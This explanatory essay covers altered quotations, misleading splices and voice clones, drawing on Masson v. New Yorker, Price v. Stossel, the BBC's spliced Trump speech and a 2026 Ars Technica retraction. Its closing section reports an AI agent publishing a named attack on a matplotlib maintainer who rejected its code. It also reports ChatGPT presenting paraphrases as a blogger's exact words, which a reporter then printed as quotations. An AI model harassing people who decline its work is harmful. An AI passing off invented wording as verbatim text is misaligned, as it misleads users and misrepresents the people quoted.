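# AI Editing That Changes What a Person Appears to Have Said

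## How an edit can change what someone appears to have said

People alter one another's words whenever they pass them on. Reporters tidy quotations, radio producers cut tape, and film studios dub films by hiring actors to speak a star's lines in another language. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does all of this quickly and cheaply, along with edits that used to require the speaker to take part. It can insert a new word into a recorded sentence, make a speaker appear to speak fluent Hindi in her own voice, or produce a film of a man saying aloud what he only typed. The same tool often makes both harmless edits and ones that amount to forgery. Telling them apart requires looking at what the edit changed and what the audience believed they were reading or hearing.

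A *splice* is a cut that joins separate parts of a recording so that they seem continuous. Splicing needs no AI, and editors once did it with a razor blade. A *voice clone* is a synthetic voice made to sound like a particular person. *Re-voicing* means producing speech in a person's voice from text they did not speak on that occasion. A *deepfake* is AI-made or AI-altered media that falsely appears to be an authentic record of a real person or event. By this definition, a clip of a cloned voice is not a deepfake if an announcer introduces it as synthetic, but the same file is one if somebody passes it off as a recorded phone call.

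### Five things a quotation or recording conveys

In an invented example, a resident at a public meeting in March asks the director of a small-town clinic what the worst outcome for next year would be. She answers, "We may have to close the clinic if the grant fails," then adds that she expects the grant to come through.

Somebody in the hall took in at least five things. The first was the speaker's words, in order; a report that reproduces them exactly is *verbatim*. The second was their meaning, that closure is possible on one condition. The word "may" is a *hedge*, a word that limits how strongly a claim is made. The third was her delivery, including her tone, hesitations and accent. The fourth was the context, which included a question about the worst case before her answer and a reassurance after it. The fifth was the occasion, the fact that this woman said this to these people in March.

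Occasion is the easiest of the five to overlook because it does not appear in the sentence itself. Oishi (2025) gives a reason to care about it in *Speech act theory of quotation*, arguing that a direct quotation revives the original speaker's act, such as a warning or a promise, in front of a new audience, whereas an indirect quotation only reports that act. The director's sentence was a frank answer to worried residents, but it would have been pressure if she had sent it to the county the night before the grant vote.

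### Six edits to one sentence

The director's sentence is rougher on tape than in the version above. She said, "We, um, may have to close the clinic if the grant fail", where "fail" is the local dialect's form of the verb.

The lightest edit removes the "um". Many newsrooms do this routinely. The Canadian Journalism Foundation's *cleaning quotes* reports that the stylebook of the Canadian Press news agency tells writers to remove "ahs" and meaningless repetitions, to correct slips that would embarrass the speaker needlessly, and otherwise to leave quotations alone. The edit removes a little of the delivery, so a reader no longer knows that she hesitated before "may".

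Changing "fail" to "fails" looks just as innocent and preserves the meaning, but it removes dialect, and dialect is a clue to who a person is. The same stylebook quotes a fisherman who did not want "our money took to Toronto", and warns that correcting him would take the life out of the story. The Indiana University Media School's *How much tampering with quotations can journalists ethically do?* describes people who were irritated that a reporter had turned their spare way of talking into standard English. It also describes the opposite mistake, in which readers of an *Esquire* story by David Finkel thought a homeless woman sounded too good and wrongly assumed that he had cleaned up her remarks.

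The number of words an edit changes is a poor measure of the damage it does. Changing "may" to "will" replaces one short word but does far more harm than the two previous edits together, because it turns a possibility into a forecast. Cutting the condition misleads readers without adding a false word. "We may have to close the clinic" contains only her own words, in their original order, but a reader cannot tell that closure depends on the grant.

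A translation can replace almost every word and still keep the speaker's meaning. In "Quizá tengamos que cerrar la clínica si falla la subvención", "quizá" ("perhaps") keeps the hedge and "si" ("if") keeps the condition, so a Spanish reader learns what the residents learned. The translation loses her hesitation and her accent, and a reader who isn't told that it is a translation may also think she spoke Spanish.

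Last, suppose that a radio station takes the director's sentence from the minutes of the meeting and plays it in a clone of her voice. The words and meaning are hers, but software produced the tone, and it might have made her sound bored or close to tears. The listener also mistakes the clip for a recording of the meeting or of an interview. If the director had only written the sentence in a private letter to her board, the clip would make it seem that she had said it publicly.

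| Edit | Words | Meaning | Delivery | Context | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "um" | Barely changed | Same | Hesitation lost | Same | Same |
| "fail" becomes "fails" | Slightly changed | Same | Dialect lost | Same | Same |
| "may" becomes "will" | One word changed | Changed | Same in print | Same | Same |
| Cut "if the grant fails" | Shortened | Changed | Same in print | Same | Same |
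| Translate into Spanish | All changed | Same, if the translator is careful | Lost in print, replaced in dubbing | Same | Language of the event hidden, unless stated |
| Voice clone reads the line | Same | Same | Invented | Same, if the story supplies it | Changed |

None of the six changes the context, but changing it is easy. A reporter can leave out the resident's question, so that the director seems to have raised the subject of closure unprompted. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Quote approval and accurate quotation* (2012) remarked that a quotation can be verbatim and still mislead. Splicing changes the context more thoroughly. If the director said "No, never" when asked about parking charges, an editor could attach that answer to a question about whether the clinic is safe, and every word would still be authentic. Transcripts can be spliced too. Language Log's *Omissions and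 misrepresentations that could influence interpretations* recounts a dispute over the Nixon White House tapes in which a critic accused a historian of presenting an evening recording and a morning recording as one conversation.

### What readers take quotation marks to mean

The schoolroom rule is that quotation marks belong only around a word-for-word repetition. In *Quotation Marks*, a chapter of a book on the history of quoting, Ruth Finnegan cites a standard manual that gives this rule. Researchers who build software to find quotations also use it. *DirectQuote* (2021), a collection of quotations from news articles, defines a direct quotation as a verbatim transcript and an indirect one as a version that changes the words but keeps the meaning. For fiction, *NightmareDiscourseBench* (2026) defines direct speech as spoken words that the narrator reports verbatim.

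Replacing a word with a synonym is usually acceptable in ordinary prose, but inside quotation marks it can make a true statement false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "'Bachelor' has eight letters", which is true. If "unmarried man" replaces "Bachelor" inside the inner marks, the sentence becomes false, although the two expressions mean the same thing.

Readers' habit of applying this rule is fairly recent, though. Finnegan traces quotation marks to the *diplē*, an arrowhead that ancient Greek editors put in the margin beside anything noteworthy, and notes that the fifteenth-century Gutenberg Bible had none. Older writers quoted speech with no way to be exact. The newsletter Capital Gains points out that Thucydides told his readers he had no verbatim texts and was trying to give the original point.

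Newspapers also break the rule more often than their stylebooks suggest. The linguist Adrienne Lehrer compared printed quotations with tapes and found, according to the Deseret News, that 40 percent of the quotations in national publications' reports of the 1984 presidential debates were not quite verbatim, and that quotations in other stories were less accurate. One candidate asked, "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?" but was quoted as asserting, "The real question is, will we be better off?"

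The best-known explanation of why people quote so loosely comes from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig in *Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990). They argued that quoting somebody is a way of demonstrating what that person did, like imitating a friend's limp. Such demonstrations are "nonserious", in that someone who imitates a limp is not limping, and someone who quotes a threat is not threatening anybody. They are also selective, because the demonstrator reproduces only the features that matter at the moment. The theory therefore covers quotations that the verbatim rule cannot handle because there is no original wording to reproduce. Blackwell et al. (2015), for example, recorded speakers quoting babies, firecrackers and cows ("The cows were like, 'Mooo'"). De Brabanter, who defends the theory, extends it even to the case that suits it least, the bare mention of a word.

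On this view, a nurse who goes home and says, in a flat and tired voice, "She was like, we might have to shut", has quoted the director well because she got the manner right, even though she got a few words wrong. It is hard to see how a newspaper could take the same liberty, at least without warning its readers. The nurse's husband can hear that she is doing an impression, but a newspaper reader sees only quotation marks and can't tell which features of the original the reporter chose to keep. Print also removes most of what a spoken demonstration shows, so readers have to rely almost entirely on the wording.

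Researchers have studied what readers expect of quotation marks less than one would like. Scholars still cite American research by Culbertson and Somerick from 1976, in which more than 80 percent of people took quotation marks to mean literal transcription. Journalism professors gave different answers when the *American Journalism Review* asked whether readers expect every word to be exact. Ed Cray replied, "Of course. What else are quote marks for?" Jon Franklin thought that some do and some don't, and that journalists worry about it more than readers do.

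Experiments give Cray some indirect support. In *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Mental Representations*, Eerland, Engelen and Zwaan (2013) had people read sentences in direct or indirect speech and then tested their memory. Direct speech left a firmer memory of the exact wording, but it did not make the things mentioned in a sentence any quicker to recognise. In two experiments with 188 readers each, the score for sensitivity to wording was 1.88 after direct speech and 1.55 after indirect speech in the first, and 1.90 and 1.57 in the second. The effect is small, but it suggests that readers pay some extra attention to words inside quotation marks, and they may remember a wrong word there better for the same reason.

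Exact words also protect a speaker from other people's inferences. In *The Verbatim Access Effect* (2018), participants doing a decoy task received a message that denied suggesting they were too slow, then urged them to give the first response that came to mind. Many later agreed that the message had called them slow, but fewer did so when they could see the exact text. Exact wording matters because people hold speakers to account by quoting them as evidence of the views they really hold, as *Quote … Unquote* (2006), a study of quotation in argument, observes. If a paraphrase appears inside quotation marks, readers can't check it against the speaker's actual words and don't realize that they can't.

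### Why a recording carries more weight

A printed quotation is the testimony of a reporter who heard something, wrote it down and vouches for it. In an ordinary recording, the sound of the director's voice physically caused the signal on the tape, so the tape can be accurate even if nobody understood or remembered her sentence. People therefore use recordings to settle arguments about quotations. Lehrer used tapes this way, and so did Haapanen (2017), who compared recordings of interviews with the published articles for *Quoting Practices in Written Journalism* and then had the journalists reconstruct their decisions. Some interview subjects keep their own recordings for the same purpose.

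The tape recorder also seems to have made editors stricter about quotations. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word* found that most journalists did not want the freedom to alter quotations, "now that the tape recorder has come along". But in Language Log's *Journalistic quotation accuracy*, the linguist Mark Liberman complains that newspapers still print paraphrases as quotations and seldom correct them, even when independent audio exists.

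A recording also captures how the words were spoken, which readers of a printed quotation have to imagine. In *Mental Simulations of Phonological Representations Are Causally Linked to Silent Reading*, Yao (2021) found that tongue twisters interfered more with silent reading when they appeared as direct speech than as indirect speech, which suggests that readers sound out a quoted voice in their heads. Haapanen and Perrin (2017), in *Media and Quoting*, treat the *sound bite*, a short recorded extract, as broadcasting's counterpart to the printed quotation. Its listeners hear the speaker's hesitation and draw conclusions about whether the speaker is frightened or evasive.

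Recordings have never been fully trustworthy. Splicing is as old as tape editing, and Liberman's Language Log post *Jonah Lehrer, Bob Dylan, and journalistic unquotations* lists an earlier post of his, from 2007, about "audio photoshopping" at the American broadcaster NPR. But a splice had to use sounds the speaker had made, whereas a voice clone can generate new ones. Listeners who assume that the person they recognize actually spoke the words will be wrong about the delivery and the occasion, even when every word is right.

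### Four ways to judge an edit

Courts, editors, lawmakers and AI developers have judged such edits by one or more of four tests. Under the exact wording test, the edited version must reproduce the speaker's words verbatim. Under the meaning test, it must not convey something significantly different from what the speaker conveyed. American libel law uses a form of this test for altered quotations, called "material change in meaning". Under the consent test, the speaker must have agreed to the edit and to how it is used. Under the disclosure test, someone must have told the audience that the material was edited or generated.

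The answers can easily differ, as the clinic sentence shows. The cloned reading keeps the director's wording and meaning, whether or not she knows about it. The careful Spanish translation changes her wording but keeps her meaning. If, hoping to frighten the county, she approves a press release that quotes her as telling the meeting that the clinic "will" close, the quotation misreports what she said even though she fully consented to it.

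## Altered quotations and misleading cuts: libel law and newsroom rules

American judges developed the meaning test in a libel suit brought by Jeffrey Masson, a Sanskrit scholar who had retrained as a psychoanalyst. Masson became projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives in 1980, lost faith in Freudian psychology, and lost his job soon after airing his doubts in a 1981 lecture. Janet Malcolm, who wrote for *The New Yorker*, interviewed him at length, and more than 40 hours of the interviews survive on tape. Her two-part article appeared in December 1983, and Alfred A. Knopf published it as a book, *In the Freud Archives*, in 1984. Long passages are presented as direct quotations from Masson, and he comes across badly. He sued, claiming that Malcolm had made up or altered his words.

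Much of the harm to Masson came from the quotation marks. A *Boston Globe* reviewer wrote that the book portrayed him as a "grandiose egotist" and stressed that this portrait came from his own words, not Malcolm's opinion. When Masson complained in print that the book was distorted, Malcolm replied that he had said everything she quoted, "almost word for word", and that the "almost" referred only to corrected syntax.

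### Six passages in print and on tape

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), Justice Anthony Kennedy compared six printed passages with the transcripts. The last column below shows whether the Court decided that a reasonable jury could find that the printed version differed materially in meaning from what Masson said on tape.

| Passage | In print | On tape | Material difference? |
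|---|---|---|---|
| "Intellectual gigolo" | Two senior colleagues enjoyed him in private; "I was like an intellectual gigolo" | He was "a private asset but a public liability", and "much too junior" | Yes |
| "Sex, women, fun" | He would have made Freud's London house a centre of scholarship and "a place of sex, women, fun" | "Freud's library alone is priceless"; elsewhere, talk of great parties there | Yes, but a closer question |
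| "It sounded better" | He took Moussaieff as his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked" the name, which was "a return to the roots" | No |
| "I don't know why I put it in" | He tacked a "totally gratuitous" remark about the sterility of psychoanalysis onto his lecture | He added the remark because he thought it true: "I really believe it" | Yes |
| "Greatest analyst who ever lived" | Other analysts will call him the greatest "after Freud" | No other analyst shares his position: "it's me alone" | Yes |
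| "He had the wrong man" | Asked to keep silent because it was "the honorable thing to do", he refused | Asked to keep silent for honour, to save face and perhaps to get his job back, he refused | Yes |

The "gigolo" passage adds a charge that is missing from the tape. On tape, Masson said that the two colleagues, Kurt Eissler, who headed the archives, and Anna Freud, Sigmund Freud's daughter, liked talking to him in their living room but that he ranked too low for such important analysts "to be caught dead with me". The printed version keeps the contrast between a private welcome and public embarrassment but adds the phrase "intellectual gigolo". The Court read this as a person who gives up intellectual integrity for money or some other gain, which being too junior does not imply. The lower court had thought the phrase harmless because it reported what others thought of Masson. Kennedy replied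 that admitting that two respected senior colleagues held such an opinion of him could be as damaging as holding it of himself, or more so.

The Court ruled for Malcolm on "It sounded better", although she had left out most of Masson's explanation. He had told her that his grandfather changed the family name from Moussaieff to Masson in France to hide that he was Jewish. Masson took the old name back as his surname, but his wife objected that nobody could spell or pronounce it, so he settled for making it his middle name. The Court thought the difference between "just liked" and "sounded better" was immaterial because the article had conveyed the gist. That is debatable, since a man who wants to return to his roots sounds more serious than one who likes the sound of a name, and the book portrayed Masson as unserious throughout. Still, the three words seem unlikely to have lost him a friend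 or a job.

Malcolm made the "wrong man" passage misleading mainly by cutting. On tape, Masson recalled Eissler urging him to keep quiet about his dismissal because silence was honourable, because he would save face, and because the archives might take him back in a few years. His reply to all of that was, "Well, he had the wrong man." Malcolm cut the last two reasons, about three dozen words, so Masson seems to say that he is the wrong man to do the honourable thing. The trial judge had treated this as an editorial decision that courts should leave alone, but the Supreme Court disagreed and sent the passage to a jury. The edit resembles cutting "if the grant fails" from the clinic director's sentence. Both keep the speaker's real words but remove context that changes their meaning, which was part of what Masson was answering and the condition the director attached.

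### Two rules that the Court rejected

Masson was a public figure, so under American libel law he had to prove *actual malice*. This means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false, not that it acted out of spite. Carelessness is not enough; the publisher must at least have had serious doubts about the statement's truth. The plaintiff also needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a heavier burden than the usual one in civil cases. The Court therefore had to decide what counts as falsity in a quotation, and whether Malcolm knowingly published something false if she knew that Masson had not used a particular word.

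Masson argued for the exact wording test, with a small exception for corrections of grammar and syntax. In his view, a writer who goes further and prints inside quotation marks words that she knows the speaker did not use has published a knowing falsehood.

The U.S. Supreme Court thought Masson's rule would catch too many honest reporters. An interviewer who works from handwritten notes reconstructs sentences afterwards and knows that some of the words are hers. Under the rule, she would lose her constitutional protection even if she accurately conveyed the damaging things her subject had said about himself. Taping the interview doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to punctuate the speech and make sense of rambling. A reporter might also correct an obvious slip, such as one person's name used for another's, and come closer to what the speaker meant. Justice Kennedy's most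 practical reason was that nobody could tell cleaning up from rewriting without asking what the words mean to a reader, so a judge may as well start with that question.

The appeals court had gone to the other extreme, protecting an altered quotation as long as the new wording was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. It took that phrase from two earlier Supreme Court cases. In one, *Time* magazine had summarised a federal report on police brutality and left out the warning that the facts came from allegations in a civil complaint. In the other, a reviewer for *Consumer Reports* had tried to describe how a pair of loudspeakers sounded. The publishers won both cases because a writer describing an ambiguous document or an unusual sound needs room for small errors.

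Kennedy refused to extend the *Time* case's latitude for interpretation to quotations. Readers take quotation marks to mean that the writer has stopped interpreting and the subject is speaking. If journalists could put any defensible reading of an interview in quotation marks, they could attribute statements to people who never made them without fear of liability, and readers could not tell the subject's words from the writer's. People worth interviewing would also become warier of reporters. The *Time* case remains troubling for anyone who cares about hedges, because the magazine left out a warning that something was only an allegation, which is a serious omission, and was not held liable.

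### Material change in meaning

The Court adopted a rule between the two. Deliberately altering a speaker's words does not amount to knowing falsehood "unless the alteration results in a material change in the meaning conveyed". A judge compares what the person said with what the publisher printed, and asks whether the printed version would have a different effect on a reasonable reader's mind. Small inaccuracies do not matter if the gist stays the same. The difference must also bear on the speaker's reputation, because libel law exists to compensate people for damage to it.

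"Meaning" here includes the information in a sentence, but also what readers learn from how somebody spoke and from the fact that he said such a thing at all. Kennedy's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a magazine had invented the quotation, it could have hurt Lennon whether or not the comparison was accurate, because it would have shown him as the sort of man who says so. For the same reason, nobody had to decide how good an analyst Masson was. The question was whether he had bragged, and the Court did not find the "arrogant and unprofessional tone" of the printed boast in any of the tapes. The test therefore covers some of what the previous section called delivery and occasion.

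The opinion also allows for disclosure. A book labeled as historical fiction, or one that says it recreates conversations from memory, may lead a reasonable reader to take its quotations loosely. An obviously imaginary dialogue may do the same, like one that a television reviewer once printed between a station executive and a producer. Malcolm gave her readers no such signal, and she was writing in a magazine known for checking its facts. Such a notice, when it works, changes how literally readers take the quotation marks, so it does not excuse a false quotation after the event.

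Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, thought the majority had confused whether a quotation was knowingly false with whether it was harmful. On the facts the Court had to assume, Malcolm wrote that Masson had said the quoted words when she knew he had not. White considered that a knowing falsehood by any definition, and he described the majority's rule as "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". Whether the lie harmed anyone was, in his view, a separate question for a jury. But if Malcolm had falsely quoted Masson as saying that he wore contact lenses, a judge could dismiss the claim without treating the quotation as true, because nobody thinks worse of a man for wearing lenses.

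White also said that a reporter with patchy notes could leave out the quotation marks. Readers would then know they were relying on her account, and she would lose only the authority of a direct quotation she could not vouch for.

White better describes what a misquoting reporter does, since it is odd to call a sentence accurate when its author knows that nobody said it. The disagreement mattered less in practice than its tone suggests. The justices agreed that five of the six passages should survive. The only passage White and the majority disagreed about was "it sounded better", which he would have let a jury consider if reasonable jurors could have found it libellous. The larger disagreement was over who should measure the change in meaning, and White feared that judges would do it from their own point of view.

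None of this established that Malcolm had invented anything. The lower courts had ended the case before a trial, so the Supreme Court had to resolve factual disputes in Masson's favour. Malcolm maintained that some of the quotations came from conversations she had not taped, such as while the two were walking or driving, and that she had typed up her notes and thrown the originals away. Masson denied that she had taken any notes. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991)*, the case went through two jury trials. The second jury found that some of the statements were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not written them with the recklessness that libel requires. The appeals court upheld the verdict against Masson.

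A publisher can therefore print a false and damaging quotation without being held liable. A reporter who printed a quotation made up by an AI tool, with no suspicion that it was false, might also avoid liability. The quotation would differ from what the person actually said, but liability also depends on what the reporter knew.

### When every word is genuine

Kennedy remarked in passing that an exact quotation can distort meaning when taken out of context. Nearly two decades later, a federal appeals court applied that remark to a television programme. On 23 March 2007, ABC's *20/20* ran a report by John Stossel on wealthy preachers and what they did with donations. Stossel introduced Frederick Price, a Los Angeles minister with a congregation of over 22,000, by saying that he "boasts". The programme then cut to Price saying in the pulpit, "I live in a 25-room mansion. I have my own $6 million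 yacht." He went on to claim a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars.

Price had said all of it in a sermon, but he was speaking as a hypothetical man who owned a great deal and was spiritually unfulfilled. ABC broadcast a retraction and an apology in May 2007, but Price still sued.

ABC's argument, which many viewers would find persuasive, was that Price really was rich. He often said so himself, since he preached that God rewards believers with prosperity. He had a $4.6 million house, a Rolls-Royce and an $8,500 watch, and travelled in his church's Gulfstream jet. The trial judge compared the possessions in the clip with the ones Price actually enjoyed, found the portrayal more or less accurate, and dismissed the claim.

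Judge Mary Schroeder, writing for the court in *Price v. Stossel* (2010), ruled that the district court had made the wrong comparison. A court checks an ordinary accusation, such as a website's claim that a politician owes his family money, against the facts. But *Masson* requires it to check a quotation against what the speaker said. In the clip Price appeared to be describing himself, while in the sermon he was describing somebody else. This changed the meaning materially, even though ABC altered no words within the clip. Schroeder added that the error mattered more on television, where viewers see and hear the man speaking.

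This reasoning rules out the common excuse that a doctored quotation is something the person would say, or is true of him anyway. An editor who believes that Price is boastful can say so and produce evidence, but she cannot create that evidence by changing who a sentence is about. The verb "boasts" also did half of the damage, and an editor who checked only the clip against the master tape would have missed the problem because the two matched exactly.

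The decision is a narrow precedent. ABC had chosen to contest only whether the clip was false, so it did not have to hand over evidence about what its staff had intended. Schroeder held that Price could probably prove the clip was false, and expressed no view on intent or damages. She also dismissed his claim that the programme had implied he was a criminal.

### The BBC's edit of Donald Trump's speech

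The most expensive dispute over a splice so far concerns about twelve seconds of a BBC documentary, *Trump: A Second Chance?* The current-affairs programme *Panorama* broadcast it on 28 October 2024, a week before the American presidential election. It included an extract from the speech Donald Trump gave in Washington on 6 January 2021, before a crowd of his supporters attacked the Capitol.

In *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC*, Turley (2026) prints the broadcast wording beside the original. In the film, Trump tells the crowd, "We're going to walk down to the Capitol and I'll be there with you." He continues without any apparent break, "And we fight. We fight like hell", and warns that if they do not, they will not have a country any more.

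The two remarks came 55 minutes apart. In the speech, Trump followed the line about walking to the Capitol with "we're going to cheer on our brave senators and congressmen and women". The line about fighting came after a complaint that something had gone wrong with the election. The word "And" linked the fighting to that complaint in the speech but to the march in the film, which helped to hide the join. If Turley's transcript is right, the film rearranged even the first sentence, since Trump said "I'll be there with you" a few phrases before he named the Capitol. The film also left out his statement that the crowd would march to "peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard".

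The edit caused little public controversy for a year. Then a leaked internal memo cited it as evidence of possible political bias, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump defamation lawsuit against BBC may continue, judge rules*. The BBC admitted that the edit was misleading and apologised. Its director-general, Tim Davie, and the chief executive of its news division, Deborah Turness, resigned in November 2025. Trump sued the BBC in a federal court in Florida in December 2025.

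He asked for at least $10 billion, half for defamation and half under a Florida consumer-protection law. The BBC concedes that it misled viewers but denies that it defamed Trump or caused him any real harm. It also disputes that a Florida court has jurisdiction over the case. According to 凤凰网's *特朗普索赔100亿美元案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the appeal, the BBC argued that it had made the film in London and never broadcast it in the United States.

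On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz dismissed the consumer-protection claim and let the defamation claim proceed. The New Indian Express's *US judge rejects BBC bid to dismiss Trump defamation suit* (2026) quotes his description of the splice as "not trimming around the edges but creating something different". Kuntz thought the length of the gap between the remarks made it plausible that the BBC knew, or should have known, that the result was untrue, because somebody who joins sentences from opposite ends of a speech would almost certainly notice that the speaker did not say them together.

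At this stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff has alleged enough to proceed, and Kuntz expressly left open whether Trump can prove his allegations. Trump will have to show knowledge or recklessness, because *Masson* rules out liability for negligence, and he must show it in the people who made the documentary. His lawyers pointed to other BBC items about him, including a 2022 episode of *Newsnight*. Kuntz accepted these for now as evidence of a careless attitude, although Trump had not alleged that the documentary's makers were involved in them.

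The BBC then asked a higher court to stop the case. Larson (2026), in *BBC Loses Long-Shot Appeal to Throw Out Trump Defamation Lawsuit*, reports that three appeal judges in Atlanta refused on 1 December, without a written opinion. The refusal is weak evidence about the merits, because the BBC had asked for a writ of mandamus, an extraordinary order available only when a judge has made a clear legal error and waiting for an ordinary appeal would cause irreparable harm. The case now heads towards a trial in 2027. Trump must first give sworn testimony, which the BBC accused him of dodging, by 11 December 2026. If he fails to appear, the court could penalise him, possibly by dismissing his suit.

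The BBC's position on falsity looks weak. The film showed Trump urging people to march on the Capitol and fight, which he had not said in either passage. The BBC might argue that the splice kept the gist because the speech as a whole conveyed the same message. *Price* would be an obstacle, though a court in Florida does not have to follow it. Under *Price*, a quotation has to match what the speaker said, so what Trump wanted to happen on 6 January would not determine whether the splice was accurate, just as the size of Price's house did not determine whether his quotation was. The BBC has stronger arguments on knowledge and damage. Trump won the election a week after the broadcast, and it is hard to identify what harm the twelve seconds did him.

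### What newsrooms forbid that libel law allows

Davie and Turness announced their resignations before Trump filed his suit. News organisations judge edits by their own rules, which are usually stricter than the law and apply even when nobody sues.

The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency whose stylebook many other newsrooms use, has long told its reporters never to alter a quotation, even to correct grammar or word choice. A reporter can faithfully paraphrase an ungrammatical or unclear sentence, but should leave it out if it is too unclear to paraphrase. Reporters may mark an omission with an ellipsis, but the AP discourages frequent use and warns against any cut that distorts the meaning. It has traditionally kept square brackets out of news copy because the old news wires could not transmit them, and has told writers to use parentheses or rewrite the sentence instead. For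 recorded speech, it permits technical repairs that don't change the content, such as adjusting the volume or reducing noise on a telephone line.

The AP's rule against altering quotations is nearly the one that Masson proposed and the Supreme Court rejected, except that Masson would have allowed corrections to grammar. It is also stricter than the Canadian Press stylebook, which allows some corrections. An AP reporter could not have printed "it sounded better". She could have written, without quotation marks, that Masson took back the old family name because he liked it and because it felt like a return to his roots. That paraphrase is as short as Malcolm's version and truer to the conversation, though less lively. White also recommended paraphrasing to reporters who were unsure of their notes.

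The agency can adopt a rule that would be harsh as law because a reporter who breaks it faces a correction or an unpleasant talk with an editor, while a libel defendant may face a ruinous judgment. The rule also protects people whom libel law does not. Suppose Malcolm had invented a modest, generous remark and attributed it to Masson. He would have had no libel claim, because the remark would not have hurt his reputation, but her readers would have been just as misinformed.

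A ban on altering quoted words can make a tired mayor or a recent immigrant look foolish by preserving every slip, unless the reporter paraphrases instead. More seriously, the ban would not have stopped ABC, because Price's words were all his own. Broadcasters also need a rule about context and how clips are joined. The BBC's editorial guidelines tell staff not to mislead audiences materially, and treat editing as one way they might do so. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, expects broadcasters to represent people's contributions fairly when they edit a programme. Under both rules, producers may shorten an answer or drop a digression, as long as viewers get a fair idea of what the person said.

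Editors applying the words "materially" and "fairly" must make much the same judgment that Kennedy left to judges and juries. But when deciding whether to correct a misleading cut, they need not consider the other questions in a libel case, such as whether the cut harmed the speaker's reputation or whether anybody meant to deceive. The BBC can therefore apologise for the *Panorama* edit without contradicting its denial that it defamed Trump.

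### Does all journalism do this?

Journalists accused of doctoring a quotation often reply that everybody edits, and this defense has considerable merit. Kennedy wrote that a speaker's full and exact statement appears "in only rare circumstances", even when the reporter has a tape. Any twelve-second clip of a speech that lasted over an hour omits nearly all of it, and whoever picks the clip is making a claim about which part mattered. A producer who wanted to make Trump look gentle could have broadcast only the line about marching peacefully, without any splice.

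The reply is right that reporters cannot reproduce everything exactly, so the law could not sensibly require them to. But a reporter need not put her reconstruction inside quotation marks, as White pointed out, and if she has the tape, she can check the wording against it. Malcolm had the recordings and no pressing deadline, and the Court listed both facts among the evidence from which a jury could infer that she had altered the quotations deliberately or recklessly.

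Selecting an extract is also different from joining two together. News viewers know that a short extract comes from something longer, but nothing in the picture suggests to them that two sentences which run together on screen were spoken 55 minutes apart. Kuntz drew a related distinction between this case and Trump's failed suits against other news organisations. He said those companies had been reporting on a story, whereas here "the news entity created the story".

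*Panorama* could easily have kept both remarks without misleading viewers about their timing. A narrator could have said "nearly an hour later" between them, or the editor could have made the cut visible. Viewers would then have known that Trump did not make the remarks consecutively. They would still not have heard what he said about cheering on the senators or marching peacefully, and editors could reasonably disagree about whether the film should have included those words.

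An ellipsis in print has the same limitation. If the "wrong man" passage had included one, Malcolm's readers would have known that words were missing, but not that those words contained a job offer. Masson would still have seemed to be turning down a plea to behave honourably.

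## Quotations rewritten by AI: the Ars Technica retraction and the broadcasters' audit

Janet Malcolm had the tapes and the *Panorama* team had the footage, but a reporter who asks an AI assistant to pull quotations out of a document may print altered words without knowing it. Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter at the technology news site Ars Technica, did this in February 2026.

Edwards and a colleague, Kyle Orland, were writing about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had turned down a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. He identified the account as an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The account then published a post attacking him by name, and he wrote about the episode on his blog.

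### How a paraphrase got inside quotation marks

In a statement reprinted in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, Edwards later said that on Friday 13 February he was ill with Covid and working from bed, adding material from Shambaugh's newest post to a draft from the day before. He tried an experimental tool, built on the programming assistant Claude Code, to extract relevant verbatim passages for his outline. The tool did not process the post, which he attributed to content restrictions because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and got "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words rather than his actual words". The paraphrases went into his notes as quotations, and he did not check them against the blog before using them.

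Edwards rightly tried to get Shambaugh's exact words. But ChatGPT's sentences were grammatical, on topic and plausible for him, so nothing in the notes showed that Shambaugh hadn't said them.

Shambaugh noticed the fabricated quotes because he was reading coverage of his own story. Ars Technica had not contacted him, but its article included what he called "some nice quotes from my blog post" in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had written none of them. In one, he appeared to warn that false material could "become part of a persistent public record". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* includes another: "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

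Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT to fetch quotations and that it had made some up because his site blocks AI programs from reading it. If he was right, giving ChatGPT the text would solve the problem. But Edwards said that ChatGPT had the text and still did not reproduce it. Edwards's account is better evidence because he was there, though it relies on his memory of an afternoon when he had a fever.

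The invented sentences were not far from Shambaugh's views. In the post that exposed them, he raised a similar worry in rougher language, warning that one person with a hundred agents could gather information, add fake details and post "defamatory rants" that affect thousands. He would probably have had a weak libel claim under *Masson*, because the false quotations kept much of the gist and made him look thoughtful. But Ars Technica applied the exact wording test, which the quotations failed. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, wrote in *Editor’s Note* (2026), "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said."

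The site removed the article on the day it appeared, according to 404 Media. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later, the same day as Fisher's note, but a reader's comment under Shambaugh's post reproduces a staff message announcing the removal on the Friday afternoon. Fisher apologised to Shambaugh and to readers. By the end of the month the site had dismissed Edwards, as Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026) confirmed. In April the site published *Our newsroom AI policy* (2026), which it had promised readers during the affair. Aftermath's writer was unimpressed, pointing out that Shambaugh's post was only a couple of pages of plain English. Copying two sentences from it would have taken Edwards less time than consulting two AI tools.

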